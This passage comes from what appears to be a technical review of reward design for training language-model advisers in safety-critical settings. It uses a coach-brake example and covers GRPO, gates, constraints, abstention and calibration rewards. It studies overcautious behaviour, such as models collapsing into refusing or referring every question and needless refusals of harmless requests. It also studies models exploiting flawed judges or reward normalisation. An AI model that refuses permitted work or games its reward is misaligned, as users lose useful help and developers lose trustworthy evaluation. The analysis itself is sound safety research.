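The gains are small but consistent. The scores are hard to compare with others because the judge was Qwen3-32B. A score of 0.788 would put a small open model far above the 0.60 that o3 received in OpenAI's test, but that gap is due more to the judge and the training than to medical skill.

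Lan and colleagues attribute the gains to reward variance. Averaging several groups shrinks the differences between answers, which they argue weakens the training signal. In their measurements, the combined reward had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for single groups. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as in their own formula, so shrinking all the differences between answers by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. A more likely explanation is that each stage ranks the answers differently and gives the model a clearer target.

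Alternation poses its own risk for safety advice because none of the five groups covers safety. During the stage that rewards communication, the reward does not penalize a clear, friendly answer that tells the driver to carry on. The order of the stages also affected the results, so the developer has to search for a good order.

Even when a developer keeps the sum, the weights may not have the intended effect. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that express a degree of confidence in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. The score for a criterion is the logarithm of the judge's probability for "yes" minus the logarithm of its probability for "no". They define a criterion's reward gain as its average score among answers that actually meet it, minus its average score among answers that don't. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain.

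With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains on one dataset averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. Suppose that in the coach rubric the judge has low confidence on "says the journey can continue", with a gain of 13, and high confidence on "says to contact control", with a gain of 31. The first criterion has a weight of 6, so its influence is 6 × 13 = 78. The second has a weight of 3, but its influence is 3 × 31 = 93. Advice to contact control would therefore more than cancel the effect of saying the journey can continue.

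Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. On that dataset, the gains from these verdicts varied even more, relative to their average, than the gains from the confidence scores. If the judge detects only half of all invented rules and never produces false positives, the average deduction for an invented rule is 1.5 instead of 3.

Rescaling every criterion to have the same gain made the rankings worse, even though the rescaling used the true labels. The share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This is partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors.

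Fan and colleagues instead limit how far any one criterion can separate two answers. They estimate a typical low score and a typical high score from the current group and cut off scores beyond them. This gave the best rankings of the methods they compared, and the best result on a writing test when used as a reward in GRPO. They did not test it on safety advice, and in their rankings they counted an answer as better simply because it met more criteria.

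Using such a limit with an expert's weights could bring each criterion's influence closer to what the expert intended. The answer that tells the coach driver to stop, call, check and then drive on would still score 0.4 under the written weights.

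## Rewards that price dangerous errors, refusals and referrals separately

When a rubric adds up points, good advice can offset dangerous advice. An answer that tells the coach driver to stop, make the checks and then finish the journey can therefore outscore a plain referral. Some researchers object to adding up points at all, whatever the weights. They think dangerous advice should fail an answer regardless of what else it gets right, just as a driving examiner fails a candidate who runs a red light, however well the candidate parked.

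If a reward only penalises dangerous advice, a model can avoid nearly all penalties by giving no advice, so training would favour answer C ("ask a professional") for every question. A developer who scores safety separately, rather than adding it to the other scores, therefore also has to decide how much reward to give a refusal or a referral.

### Sums, gates and limits

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, used an equally weighted sum of four scores as the reward. A small reward model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. After GRPO training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, their smallest model's safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70. The same reward model supplied the training signal and measured the result, so part of the rise may reflect flaws in its scoring. If the trained model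 had still failed on very sensitive prompts, Li and colleagues planned to give safety more weight and continue training.

Equal weights would score the unsafe coach answer above the referral. If the answer that ends with finishing the journey gets 1 for politeness, meaningfulness and actionability but 0 for safety, its average is 0.75. If the referral gets 1 for politeness, 0.6 for meaningfulness, 0.2 for actionability and 1 for safety, its average is 0.70.

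A gate multiplies the other scores by the safety score instead of adding them to it, so an answer with a safety score of 0 gets a total reward of 0. The driving planner in *Plan-R1* uses this kind of gate for collisions.

A constraint works differently again. The developer sets a limit d on the share of dangerous answers, and training maximises the ordinary reward while a multiplier λ charges for going over the limit:

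$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big[ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big) \Big]$$

J_R is the model's average reward and J_C is the share of its answers that are dangerous. After each round of training, the multiplier rises if J_C is above the limit d and falls if it is below. For example, if the limit is 1%, the current rate is 5% and the multiplier changes by ten times the difference, one round adds 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) applied this idea to language models before GRPO existed, rewarding helpfulness and limiting harm.

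The table shows the two coach answers' scores under each rule. For the gate and the constraint, the ordinary reward is the average of the three non-safety marks.

| Rule | Stop, check, then finish the journey | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four marks | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Gate | 0 | 0.60 |
| Constraint, after one round (λ = 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Constraint, after two rounds (λ = 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.60 |

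A constraint removes the need to guess the right penalty in advance, because the multiplier keeps rising until the model gives few enough dangerous answers. But the limit applies to an average, so a model that stays exactly at 1% gives 100 dangerous answers in 10,000, and all 100 could be about a single topic, such as brakes.

A gate applies to every answer, but it depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge overlooks the last sentence of the dangerous answer, that answer gets full marks. If it wrongly flags answer B, the best answer in the group gets zero. A strict gate also gives every unsafe answer the same zero, so when a group contains only unsafe answers, the model can't learn which is least bad.

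### Refusing a bad request and advising an honest person

Most of the recent designs deal with malicious users, such as someone asking for help with a crime, whose requests the model should refuse at least in part. The coach driver, however, wants the same thing as the safety manager, and the danger is that the model will give him a wrong answer. A reward that works well against misuse may do nothing to prevent wrong answers.

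Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, describe TARS, a method that rewards answers to harmful and harmless prompts differently:

$$r = r_f \times \begin{cases} r_s & \text{for a harmful prompt} \\ r_n & \text{for a harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

The format term r_f is 1 if the reasoning is in the right place and 0 otherwise. For r_s, a moderation program scores the answer from 0 to 1 for harms such as hate and violence. r_s is 1 if the highest score is below 0.1, and 1 minus that score otherwise. For r_n, a reward model trained on general preferences scores how well the answer does the task.

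GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so safety and helpfulness never compete within a group. The developer instead balances them by choosing the mix of prompts. Kim and colleagues tried mixes in which 10% to 90% of the prompts were harmful. With more harmful prompts, the model became safer but also refused more often.

Training on harmful prompts alone made the reward level off early, shortened the replies, and led the model to refuse harmless requests as well. Adding harmless prompts prevented these problems. Adding prompts that only sound dangerous further reduced needless refusals without a loss of safety. The resulting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, balanced safety and refusals better than Llama models with up to 8 billion. Under an attack in which another language model keeps rewording a harmful request, the TARS model stayed safe in 94% of its properly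 formatted replies, compared with 73% for a model fine-tuned by imitation on the same prompts.

The closest that TARS comes to transport advice is a test question asking for advice on removing a car's driver-assistance system. The trained model did more than refuse, and considered the law, the system's purpose, the need for a professional and the owner's possible reasons.

The coach question would count as harmless, so TARS would score the answers only with the general preference model. Even if a safety term applied, the moderation program would not flag "carry on carefully", because it checks for hate and violence.

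Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, let the model decide whether to look up safety rules before it answers. (They are a different team from the one behind ExpressMind.) The rules are in an external document with 107 entries, and the reward is

$$R = P_h\, P_f\, (R_s + R_c - P_r)$$

- **Safety, R_s:** a safe answer earns 1.5 points if the prompt is harmful and 0.5 if the prompt only sounds sensitive. An unsafe answer earns 0.
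- **Compliance, R_c:** on sensitive prompts, an answer that helps earns 1 point and a refusal earns 0.
- **Lookup errors, P_r:** each faulty lookup costs 0.4 points.
- **Hallucination and format, P_h and P_f:** these are gates. If the model invents rules and pretends to have looked them up, the whole reward is zero.

The results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model show how the trade-off shifted. The safety column gives the average result across five sets of harmful requests, and the refusal column gives the average across five sets of harmless ones.

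| Version | Safe replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| One-sentence safety reminder in the prompt | 84.2% | 12.7% |
| Rule lookup, no training | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| Rule lookup, after imitation | 97.2% | 15.0% |
| Rule lookup, after imitation and reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 4.3% |

Making the model safer was easy, and even one sentence in the prompt helped a great deal. Stopping it from refusing harmless requests was harder, but reinforcement learning clearly reduced these refusals, which imitation had not done. Some of the improvement may be specific to the test. The same guard program, Qwen3-Guard, supplied the reward and graded the results, and the largest fall in refusals (from 44% to 5%) was on questions from a collection that also supplied training prompts. Refusals also fell on the other four sets, but by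 less.

The hallucination gate would suit a coach operator, because an adviser that invents a page of the manual deserves no credit for the rest of its answer. The other terms would not, because the reward is designed as if helping with a harmless request is the right thing to do, and it has no term for help that is wrong. If the brake question counted as sensitive, answer A would earn at least 1 point for complying, even if the guard program recognised it as unsafe, while answer C would earn 0.5 for being safe.

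*JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose Chinese model whose reward does have such a term. The reward has four parts: factual accuracy, safety compliance, consistent format and helpfulness. The system checks accuracy by comparing the answer with evidence retrieved from its training texts and trusted websites, which could expose the false citation in D. A stronger model checks safety against a graded list of risks, and violations bring a penalty. The paper gives no formula or weights, so it is unclear whether a helpful answer can make up for a violation. The finished model scores close to 100% on several safety tests, but this is weak evidence about the reward because the developers also redesigned the pretraining data and the fine-tuning. It is even weaker evidence about advice, since half of the 20 tests concern toxic or harmful content.

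### Rewarding safe partial help

OpenAI developed a reward for cases in which neither a full answer nor a refusal is right. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, observe that refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3 answered one question about firing circuits for fireworks in full, then flatly refused a differently worded request for the same information. Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead:

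$$r = h \times s$$

The safety score s is 1 for an answer that follows the content policy, 0 for a severe violation and somewhere between for a minor one. The helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1, is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it explains why the model cannot do that and offers a useful alternative. A model that cannot safely comply can therefore still earn a good reward, but a bare "I can't help with that" earns little.

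Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with the new reward. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models' replies to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the new-reward model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other's, and found the new-reward model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. Among unsafe answers on biological risks, a grading model rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of those from the finished GPT-5, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the two matched models give better evidence of the reward's effect.

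These tests again measured how a model handles possible misuse, although some prompts were harmless. Still, this design would be the easiest of these to adapt. The safety score would have to measure agreement with the operator's manual instead of a content policy, and the helpfulness score would distinguish C from a referral that includes the control room's number and instructions to follow until someone answers.

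A soft gate can still reward a dangerous answer more than a safe one. Suppose the judge treats "drive slowly to the next depot" as a minor violation and scores it 0.5 for safety and 1 for helpfulness. That answer earns 0.5, while a safe but thin referral with a helpfulness score of 0.3 earns 0.3. The developer has to be sure that the judge never counts an error that could kill someone as minor.

### When answering is worth the risk

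For an honest question, the model's choice is between answering and referring the driver to someone else. A reward can put a price on that choice. Let a right answer earn 1, a referral 0 and a dangerous answer −L. If the model's answer would be right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, and this is more than 0 only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty for a dangerous answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
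|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

The formula replaces a vague instruction to be careful with a threshold that a safety manager can discuss. That threshold might be 0.5 for washer fluid and 0.99 for brakes.

With L = 3, the four coach answers, A to D, score −3, 1, 0 and 1, and their advantages are −1.68, +0.76, +0.15 and +0.76. A and C had the same negative advantage under the simplest computed reward, but training now strongly discourages A and very slightly encourages C. B and D still get the same advantage. If an invented citation reduces D's reward to 0, the advantages become −1.67, +1.00, +0.33 and +0.33, and B alone has the highest.

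In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a reward of this form with L = 1 on general-knowledge questions and compared it with a binary reward, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The table shows averages over four sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B with document retrieval. R-Tuning is supervised fine-tuning that uses "I don't know" as the example answer for every question the model never answered correctly in 256 attempts.

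| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The binary reward produced the most right answers, but also a model that almost never abstains. The three-valued reward produced about 8 fewer right answers and about 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That is the better result if a wrong answer is at least as bad as a right answer is good. R-Tuning barely reduced errors in this setting, so some form of reward seems to have been necessary.

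The questions had short, checkable answers, and no one's safety depended on them. When the model answered, it was right 70% of the time, which would be far too low for advice about brakes. Increasing L may have no effect in GRPO, although it looks like an easy remedy based on the formula.

### How GRPO can cancel a penalty

Consider a group of answers with only two different rewards. A share f of the answers are dangerous, and the rest score higher by some gap g. The dangerous answers lie (1 − f)g below the group's mean, and the standard deviation is g√(f(1 − f)). Dividing one by the other gives

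$$A_{\text{dangerous}} = -\frac{(1-f)\,g}{g\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

The gap cancels. With 2 dangerous answers in a group of 8, each one gets an advantage of −1.73, whatever the penalty.

| Reward for each of the 2 dangerous answers (the other 6 earn 1) | Standard advantage | Reward minus mean, without division |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.73 | −1.5 |
| −3 | −1.73 | −3 |
| −99 | −1.73 | −75 |

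Dividing rewards by each group's standard deviation can also undo the referral threshold. A model may not fully understand a type of warning light, so that its answers are all right on some questions and all dangerous on others, and it cannot tell which case it is facing. Half the samples in every group are answers and half are referrals. A group with right answers contains the rewards 1 and 0, which become +1 for answering and −1 for referring. A group with dangerous answers contains −3 and 0, which become −1 for answering and +1 for referring. Because these effects are equally strong, training favours answering as soon as it is right more than half the time. The threshold is therefore 0.5 instead of the 0.75 the developer intended, and it would still be 0.5 if the penalty for a dangerous answer, L, were raised from 3 to 99.

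An experiment in Adaptive Safe Context Learning fits this arithmetic. The model was looking up the rules more often than necessary, so Wang and colleagues tried deducting 0.1 points for each answer to a sensitive prompt that used a lookup, expecting this to discourage lookups mildly. Within 50 training steps, the model had stopped looking up rules for those prompts altogether. If every answer in a group earns 1.5 before the deduction and half of them used a lookup, the scores are 1.4 and 1.5, and the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as with a deduction of 10 points. An operator who deducts a small amount for each search of a manual, to save computing time, could end up with a model that never searches it.

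One of several published ways around the problem is the fixed divisor in *Plan-R1*, which makes a penalty of 3 count three times as much as a penalty of 1. With this approach, an advantage of −75 (last column of the table) can dominate a whole batch, so the developer has to keep the penalties moderate.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, keep the division but change its place. In the usual order, the developer adds up the reward and the weighted costs and then standardises the total. Girgis and colleagues show that raising the multiplier for one constraint then also changes the influence of the reward and of every other constraint, because all of them share one divisor. They standardise the reward and each cost separately, and apply the multipliers afterwards:

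$$A_i = \lambda_R \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R} - \sum_k \lambda_k \frac{C_{k,i} - \bar C_k}{\sigma_{C_k}}$$

Each cost C_k is 1 if the answer breaks rule k and 0 if it doesn't. In the group with 2 dangerous answers, each dangerous answer still gets 1.73 on the cost, but the multiplier now applies to that figure, and no later division cancels the multiplier. Girgis and colleagues report that their method kept to its limits better than the usual order did, with equal or better performance, in a small grid world with lava tiles, a driving benchmark and a set of mathematics problems. None of these tests involved advice. The method also doesn't stop small differences in the ordinary reward from being scaled up to full size when every answer in a group is safe, which is a fault of the earlier approach too.

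A third variant, UCPO, replaces the standard advantages with estimates that account for uncertainty. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), which compares ways of teaching models to abstain, UCPO gives an advantage of zero to every answer in a group that has no right answers or no wrong ones. This stops a model from learning to abstain merely because all its attempts at a hard question failed, but a safety adviser may be right to learn to refer such questions.

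### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can also omit the penalty. If a model could give a reliable probability that its answer is right, the operator could set a threshold after training and have the system refer every question for which the probability falls below it. The operator could use 0.5 for questions about washer fluid and 0.99 for questions about brakes, and change either threshold without retraining the model.

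Ordinary rewards do not produce such a model. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model has no reason to admit that it is guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and use the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts.

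| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

If the answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when q equals p. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It cannot gain by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove this for any bounded score of the same family. The result fails for the logarithmic score, where the penalty for a confident error has no limit and a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than an honest attempt.

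They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require linking facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often be unsure. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so an error of 0.37 means the two differ by 37 percentage points on average.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other test sets: right | Six other test sets: calibration error |
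|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On questions like those in training, the model became almost perfectly calibrated and lost hardly any accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it was much better calibrated than the alternatives, but its calibration error of 0.21 is still too large to rely on a confidence threshold of 0.75, let alone 0.99. With an error that size, answers given with 0.8 confidence could be right 60% of the time. Operators would have to measure calibration on their own questions before relying on the model's confidence levels.

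A second model that only predicts whether the adviser is right did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 and 0.24. This approach requires training and running two large models, but it doesn't change the adviser's reward.

GRPO divides rewards by each group's standard deviation, which can also distort this reward. Suppose the model is right on three out of four similar questions, and in each question's group of samples, half state a confidence of 0.7 and half 0.8. When the answer is right, 0.8 earns 0.05 more than 0.7, and when it is wrong, 0.8 earns 0.15 less. Over the four questions these differences cancel out, because 0.7 and 0.8 are equally far from the true probability of 0.75. After the division, the differences are all the same size, so the three questions that favour 0.8 outweigh the one that favours 0.7, and the model learns to overstate its confidence. Damani and colleagues used a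 modified version of GRPO, and their model did not show this fault on its own task. A developer who adds a Brier score to standard GRPO should check for it.

The method also requires a way to tell whether an answer is right. The manual can be used to check whether the driver should stop, but D contains a correct instruction and a false citation, and a single confidence figure cannot describe both.

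### The cost of a needless referral

Critics of these rewards argue that a model will learn to refer every question to a professional, because a referral is never wrong and so is the easy way to avoid a penalty. Such a model is no use to a driver on a motorway at night. Drivers would soon stop consulting it, even when its advice was important.

The evidence partly supports this objection. On MuSiQue, the hardest question set in the *TruthRL* experiments, the three-valued reward cut wrong answers from 74% to 16%, but right answers also fell, from 26% to 15%. The model had evidently learned to decline many questions it could have answered. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can make a model collapse into abstaining. This can happen because GRPO gives a referral an advantage of +2.65 when the other seven answers in a group of eight to a hard question are wrong. Groups like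 this dominate early training, so referrals spread. Once all eight samples are referrals, every advantage is zero, and the model can no longer learn to answer even the questions it understands.

Wei and colleagues did not see a full collapse. In groups with at least one right answer, their reward pushed the model away from abstaining, and the share of abstentions in those groups fell during training. A model that often finds a right answer by itself is therefore probably less likely to collapse, which is another reason to fine-tune it on good examples first.

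A developer can also penalise referrals. If a referral loses c points instead of scoring zero, the threshold for answering falls to (L − c)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and c = 0.5, it drops from 0.75 to 0.625. A flat penalty makes the model more willing to answer every question, including those it ought to refer. Varying the penalty by question is more precise. Wei and colleagues tried a variant that gives +1 for admitting ignorance when none of the model's 256 sampled answers was right. A coach operator could similarly reward a referral where its manual requires one and penalise it where the manual gives a clear instruction.

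TARS and Adaptive Safe Context Learning both included harmless prompts in training and rewarded useful answers to them. Needless refusals fell while safety held or improved, which suggests that training need not make a model overcautious. Their tests counted refusals of innocent requests that sound alarming, such as a question about how to beat one's wife at checkers. They did not count referrals of honest questions that the model should have answered, so a developer of a transport adviser would have to build that test.

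Referrals also differ in quality. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to keep a model's refusals but add explanations and constructive alternatives, and OpenAI's reward for indirect help has a similar purpose. In the coach example, B is a referral, since it tells the driver to call control, but it gets the coach off the road first. C leaves 40 people in a moving vehicle with a possible brake fault, so a neutral score of 0 is probably too generous. If the model is unsure only because it does not know which light is on, it can ask the driver.

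## Rewards for asking the right questions before advising

A coach driver says only that "the brake warning light" is on. The adviser replies, "Stop at the next safe place, then tell me the light's colour and symbol." The driver pulls over and answers that it is an amber circle with a dashed line on each side. In this operator's manual, that symbol means a worn brake pad, and the coach may finish its journey before going to the workshop. If the driver had described a red exclamation mark, the manual would have required him to leave the coach where it was. His answer therefore determines whether 40 people have to wait for a replacement coach. The instruction to stop still comes before the question, because the driver shouldn't type at the wheel.

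None of the answers A to D includes a question. A reward based only on the final advice gives the same score to an adviser that checked the symbol and to one that guessed right. Murphy and Saenz argue that this is a safety problem, because the guesser will fail as soon as the case changes. They think training has to improve the whole procedure, including what the adviser asks, when it stops asking and what it then recommends.

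### Three simulated medical tasks

Murphy and Saenz built three simulators to measure such procedures. In the refill task, a model decides whether to renew a prescription for a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function. In the diagnostic task, it can ask about 18 findings in a patient with chest or abdominal pain. In the dosing task, it chooses between no blood thinner, a reduced dose and a full dose, weighing the risk of a clot against the risk of bleeding.

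Each simulated patient has a hidden state, such as low, moderate or high risk. At each turn the model either asks about one finding, which the simulator reports as present or absent, or commits to an action, which ends the dialogue. The score is

$$R = U[\mu][a] - 0.03\, n$$

Here μ is the hidden state, a is the action, U is a table of values that Murphy and Saenz chose by hand, and n is the number of questions. For one patient with a high-risk abdominal condition, emergency treatment after four questions scored 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83. Admitting the same patient after one question scored 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17.

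Because every probability in the simulator is known, Murphy and Saenz could calculate the best possible policy exactly. This policy asks a question only if the answer is expected to improve the decision by more than 0.03. In the diagnostic task, it asks 3.9 questions per patient on average.

### Credit for reducing uncertainty

They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, in three ways. The first, outcome-only GRPO, uses the score above as its reward. It samples eight dialogues per patient and gives every token in a dialogue the same advantage, so the training signal doesn't distinguish the questions that mattered from those that didn't.

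The second version adds credit for questions that reduce uncertainty about the hidden state:

$$\Phi_t = H(\mu \mid \text{findings before question } t) - H(\mu \mid \text{findings after it})$$

$$R_{train} = U[\mu][a] - 0.03\, n + \lambda \sum_t \Phi_t$$

H is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when the state is certain and 0.69 when two states are equally likely. If an answer moves the odds from 50–50 to 90–10, entropy falls by 0.37. With λ at 0.2, the credit is 0.07, more than twice the penalty for asking the question. A repeated question gets no credit. Test scores exclude the credit, so a model cannot raise its score just by collecting it.

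Murphy and Saenz call this credit-assignment GRPO, but all questions in a dialogue share one advantage, whether or not they helped. In the sum, each question's "after" term cancels the next question's "before" term, which leaves only the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end.

*ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives each question its own reward. It estimates how much each fact about a patient raises the model's probability of the right diagnosis, averaged over the orders in which the facts could arrive. It then rewards each question for the facts it brings out, applying the reward only to that question's tokens. On Chinese medical exam questions with half the facts hidden, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 59.3%, compared with 51.4% for GRPO with a reward only for the right answer. On MedQA, the gap was only one point.

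Murphy and Saenz's third version splits the task into an exploring phase and a committing phase. In the exploring phase, the model can only ask questions, and it is rewarded for findings that can be used to infer the hidden state. In the committing phase, it sees only those findings, and its reward is the value of the action it picks. Each phase is updated separately, so the incentive to finish early does not compete with the incentive to learn more.

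### Results on diagnosis

The table gives average scores on 60 new patients. "Moderate-risk cases solved" is the share of those cases in which at least one of 12 sampled dialogues came within 0.03 of the best policy.

| Training | Value, all cases | Value, high-risk cases | Moderate-risk cases solved | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.251 | +0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | +0.285 | +0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
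| GRPO with question credit | +0.313 | +0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Exploring and committing separated, step 40 | +0.329 | +0.248 | 63% | 4.4 |
| The same, step 60 (final) | +0.304 | +0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

Outcome-only training raised the average score, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse on high-risk patients. In half of its samples for the abdominal patient above, it asked one question and then admitted the patient.

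Giving the model credit for its questions helped most with moderate-risk patients, for whom another finding often changes the right decision. This is the most reliable result in the table because there were 35 such patients. But the model still asked about half as many questions as the best policy.

The separated version looks best at step 40, but Murphy and Saenz chose that step based on its results on the test patients. By the end of training, the version's advantage on high-risk cases had disappeared, and it was asking even more questions. It also handled harmless cases badly, because it kept investigating patients it should have sent on their way.

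Only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so the high-risk column describes how each model treated two simulated people. The outcome-only and question-credit rows average three training runs each, and their overall values overlap across runs. The other rows come from single runs. The simulated patients answer every question correctly with a yes or no, and no clinician has checked the values in U. The experiment is useful for learning how a reward affects a model's questioning, but Murphy and Saenz do not offer it as evidence about patient care.

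### Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training

In the refill task, Murphy and Saenz first fine-tuned the model on 800 example dialogues, then applied reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Value, all cases | Value, high-risk cases | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +0.386 | +0.151 | 2.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.318 | +0.195 | 2.8 |
| Then outcome-only GRPO | +0.431 | +0.032 | 1.3 |
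| Then GRPO with question credit | +0.415 | +0.043 | 1.6 |

On high-risk patients, both models trained with reinforcement learning did far worse than the fine-tuned model, and worse than the untrained one. A developer who watched only the average would miss this and call the training a success. Supervised training had taught the model to check carefully, though it also led the model to over-investigate harmless refills, and reinforcement learning removed much of the checking.

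The outcome-only model gained 0.113 in overall score, and about two fifths of that gain (0.045) came from asking 1.5 fewer questions per patient. The rest must come from higher-valued actions on ordinary patients, since the high-risk patients fared worse. The high-risk patients lost 0.163 on average, but this lowered the overall score by just 0.019 because they made up only 7 of the 60 test patients.

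GRPO then magnifies the benefit of asking fewer questions, just as it magnifies small differences in comfort between safe driving plans. Suppose four dialogues about a harmless refill contain different numbers of questions but all end in the same correct action, which earns a reward of 0.90.

| Questions asked | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 0.84 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.81 | −0.45 |
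| 4 | 0.78 | −1.34 |

Low-risk patients are much more common than high-risk ones, so training pushes the model towards short dialogues far more often than it presents a case where the third question reveals failing kidneys.

Question credit prevented this only early in training. At comparable early checkpoints, the model trained with question credit scored +0.205 on high-risk patients, while the outcome-only model had already fallen to −0.007. By the end of training, the difference was gone.

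One likely cause is that entropy gives little weight to rare dangers. Suppose that after one answer a 5% chance of an emergency remains. The remaining entropy is 0.20, so with λ at 0.2 the model can expect at most 0.04 in credit for finding out whether there is an emergency. That is enough to offset the penalty for one more question but not two, even if a missed emergency could kill the patient. Murphy and Saenz suggest that future rewards could instead measure how likely a question is to change the best action, or how much it would reduce regret.

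The measure of solved cases did not show the damage, because both reinforced models still produced at least one near-best dialogue in 12 attempts for every high-risk refill. A patient gets only one attempt, whereas a model that succeeds only one time in five has a 93% chance of at least one success in 12.

Reinforcement learning also failed to make up for examples missing from the supervised data. For the diagnostic task, Murphy and Saenz fine-tuned a model after removing 70% of the high-risk examples, then tested it on 200 patients, 14 of them high-risk. It averaged +0.337 overall and −0.285 on the high-risk patients. Further training helped the models avoid the worst outcomes more often, raising the high-risk average to +0.092 with question credit and +0.040 with the separated version. But the models did not learn the right procedure, as the share of high-risk cases with at least one near-best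 dialogue fell from 100% to 14% and 36% respectively. The overall averages fell too.

When Murphy and Saenz removed all the high-risk examples, the model did not choose emergency treatment in any sample, so reinforcement learning had no instances of that choice to reward. Before training this way, they therefore recommend comparing the best questioning policy with the best fixed action, to see whether asking can help at all, and sampling the model repeatedly, to see whether it ever follows the right procedure. If a model that gives advice about coaches never asks about air pressure when the brakes feel weak, its developer should add examples of that question before trying a new reward.

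### Can question credit cause over-questioning?

One objection to rewarding a model for asking questions is that it will ask too many. A driver stopped on a hard shoulder will not answer ten questions, and a patient with chest pain should not have to. The dosing experiments, in which the best policy asks an average of 2.77 questions, partly support this objection.

| Strength of question credit (λ) | Questions | Dialogues with only one question | Value, all cases | Value, patients at high risk of clots |
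|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 | +0.396 |
| 0 (outcome only) | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | +0.627 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | +0.825 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | +0.556 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | +0.446 |

The credit and penalty for each question explain how many questions the model asks. A useful question in this task lowers entropy by about 0.33, so it earns a credit of 0.01 when λ is 0.03, 0.033 when λ is 0.1, and 0.066 when λ is 0.2. Each question also carries a penalty of 0.03, which the credit offsets when λ is about 0.09. When λ is 0.03, a question lowers the total reward unless it improves the decision, but when λ is 0.2, it raises the total reward even if the decision stays the same. A developer can't assume the same threshold applies to another task, because in the diagnostic task the model asked too few questions even when λ was 0.2.

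However, asking the right number of questions did not raise the score. With λ at 0.1, the model matched the best policy's questioning almost exactly but still scored below the untrained model. Dosing leaves little room for improvement, since even the best policy beats the best fixed action by only 0.075. Each row also reports a single training run.

The last column is misleading on its own. Patients at risk of clots did best under the model that asked the fewest questions, because it tended to recommend strong treatment without checking. That happens to suit these patients, but it endangers those who bleed easily. A good score on high-risk cases is therefore reassuring only if the test also covers the opposite risk. For the coach, the test would have to cover both the danger of stopping in a tunnel and the danger of driving on with failing brakes.

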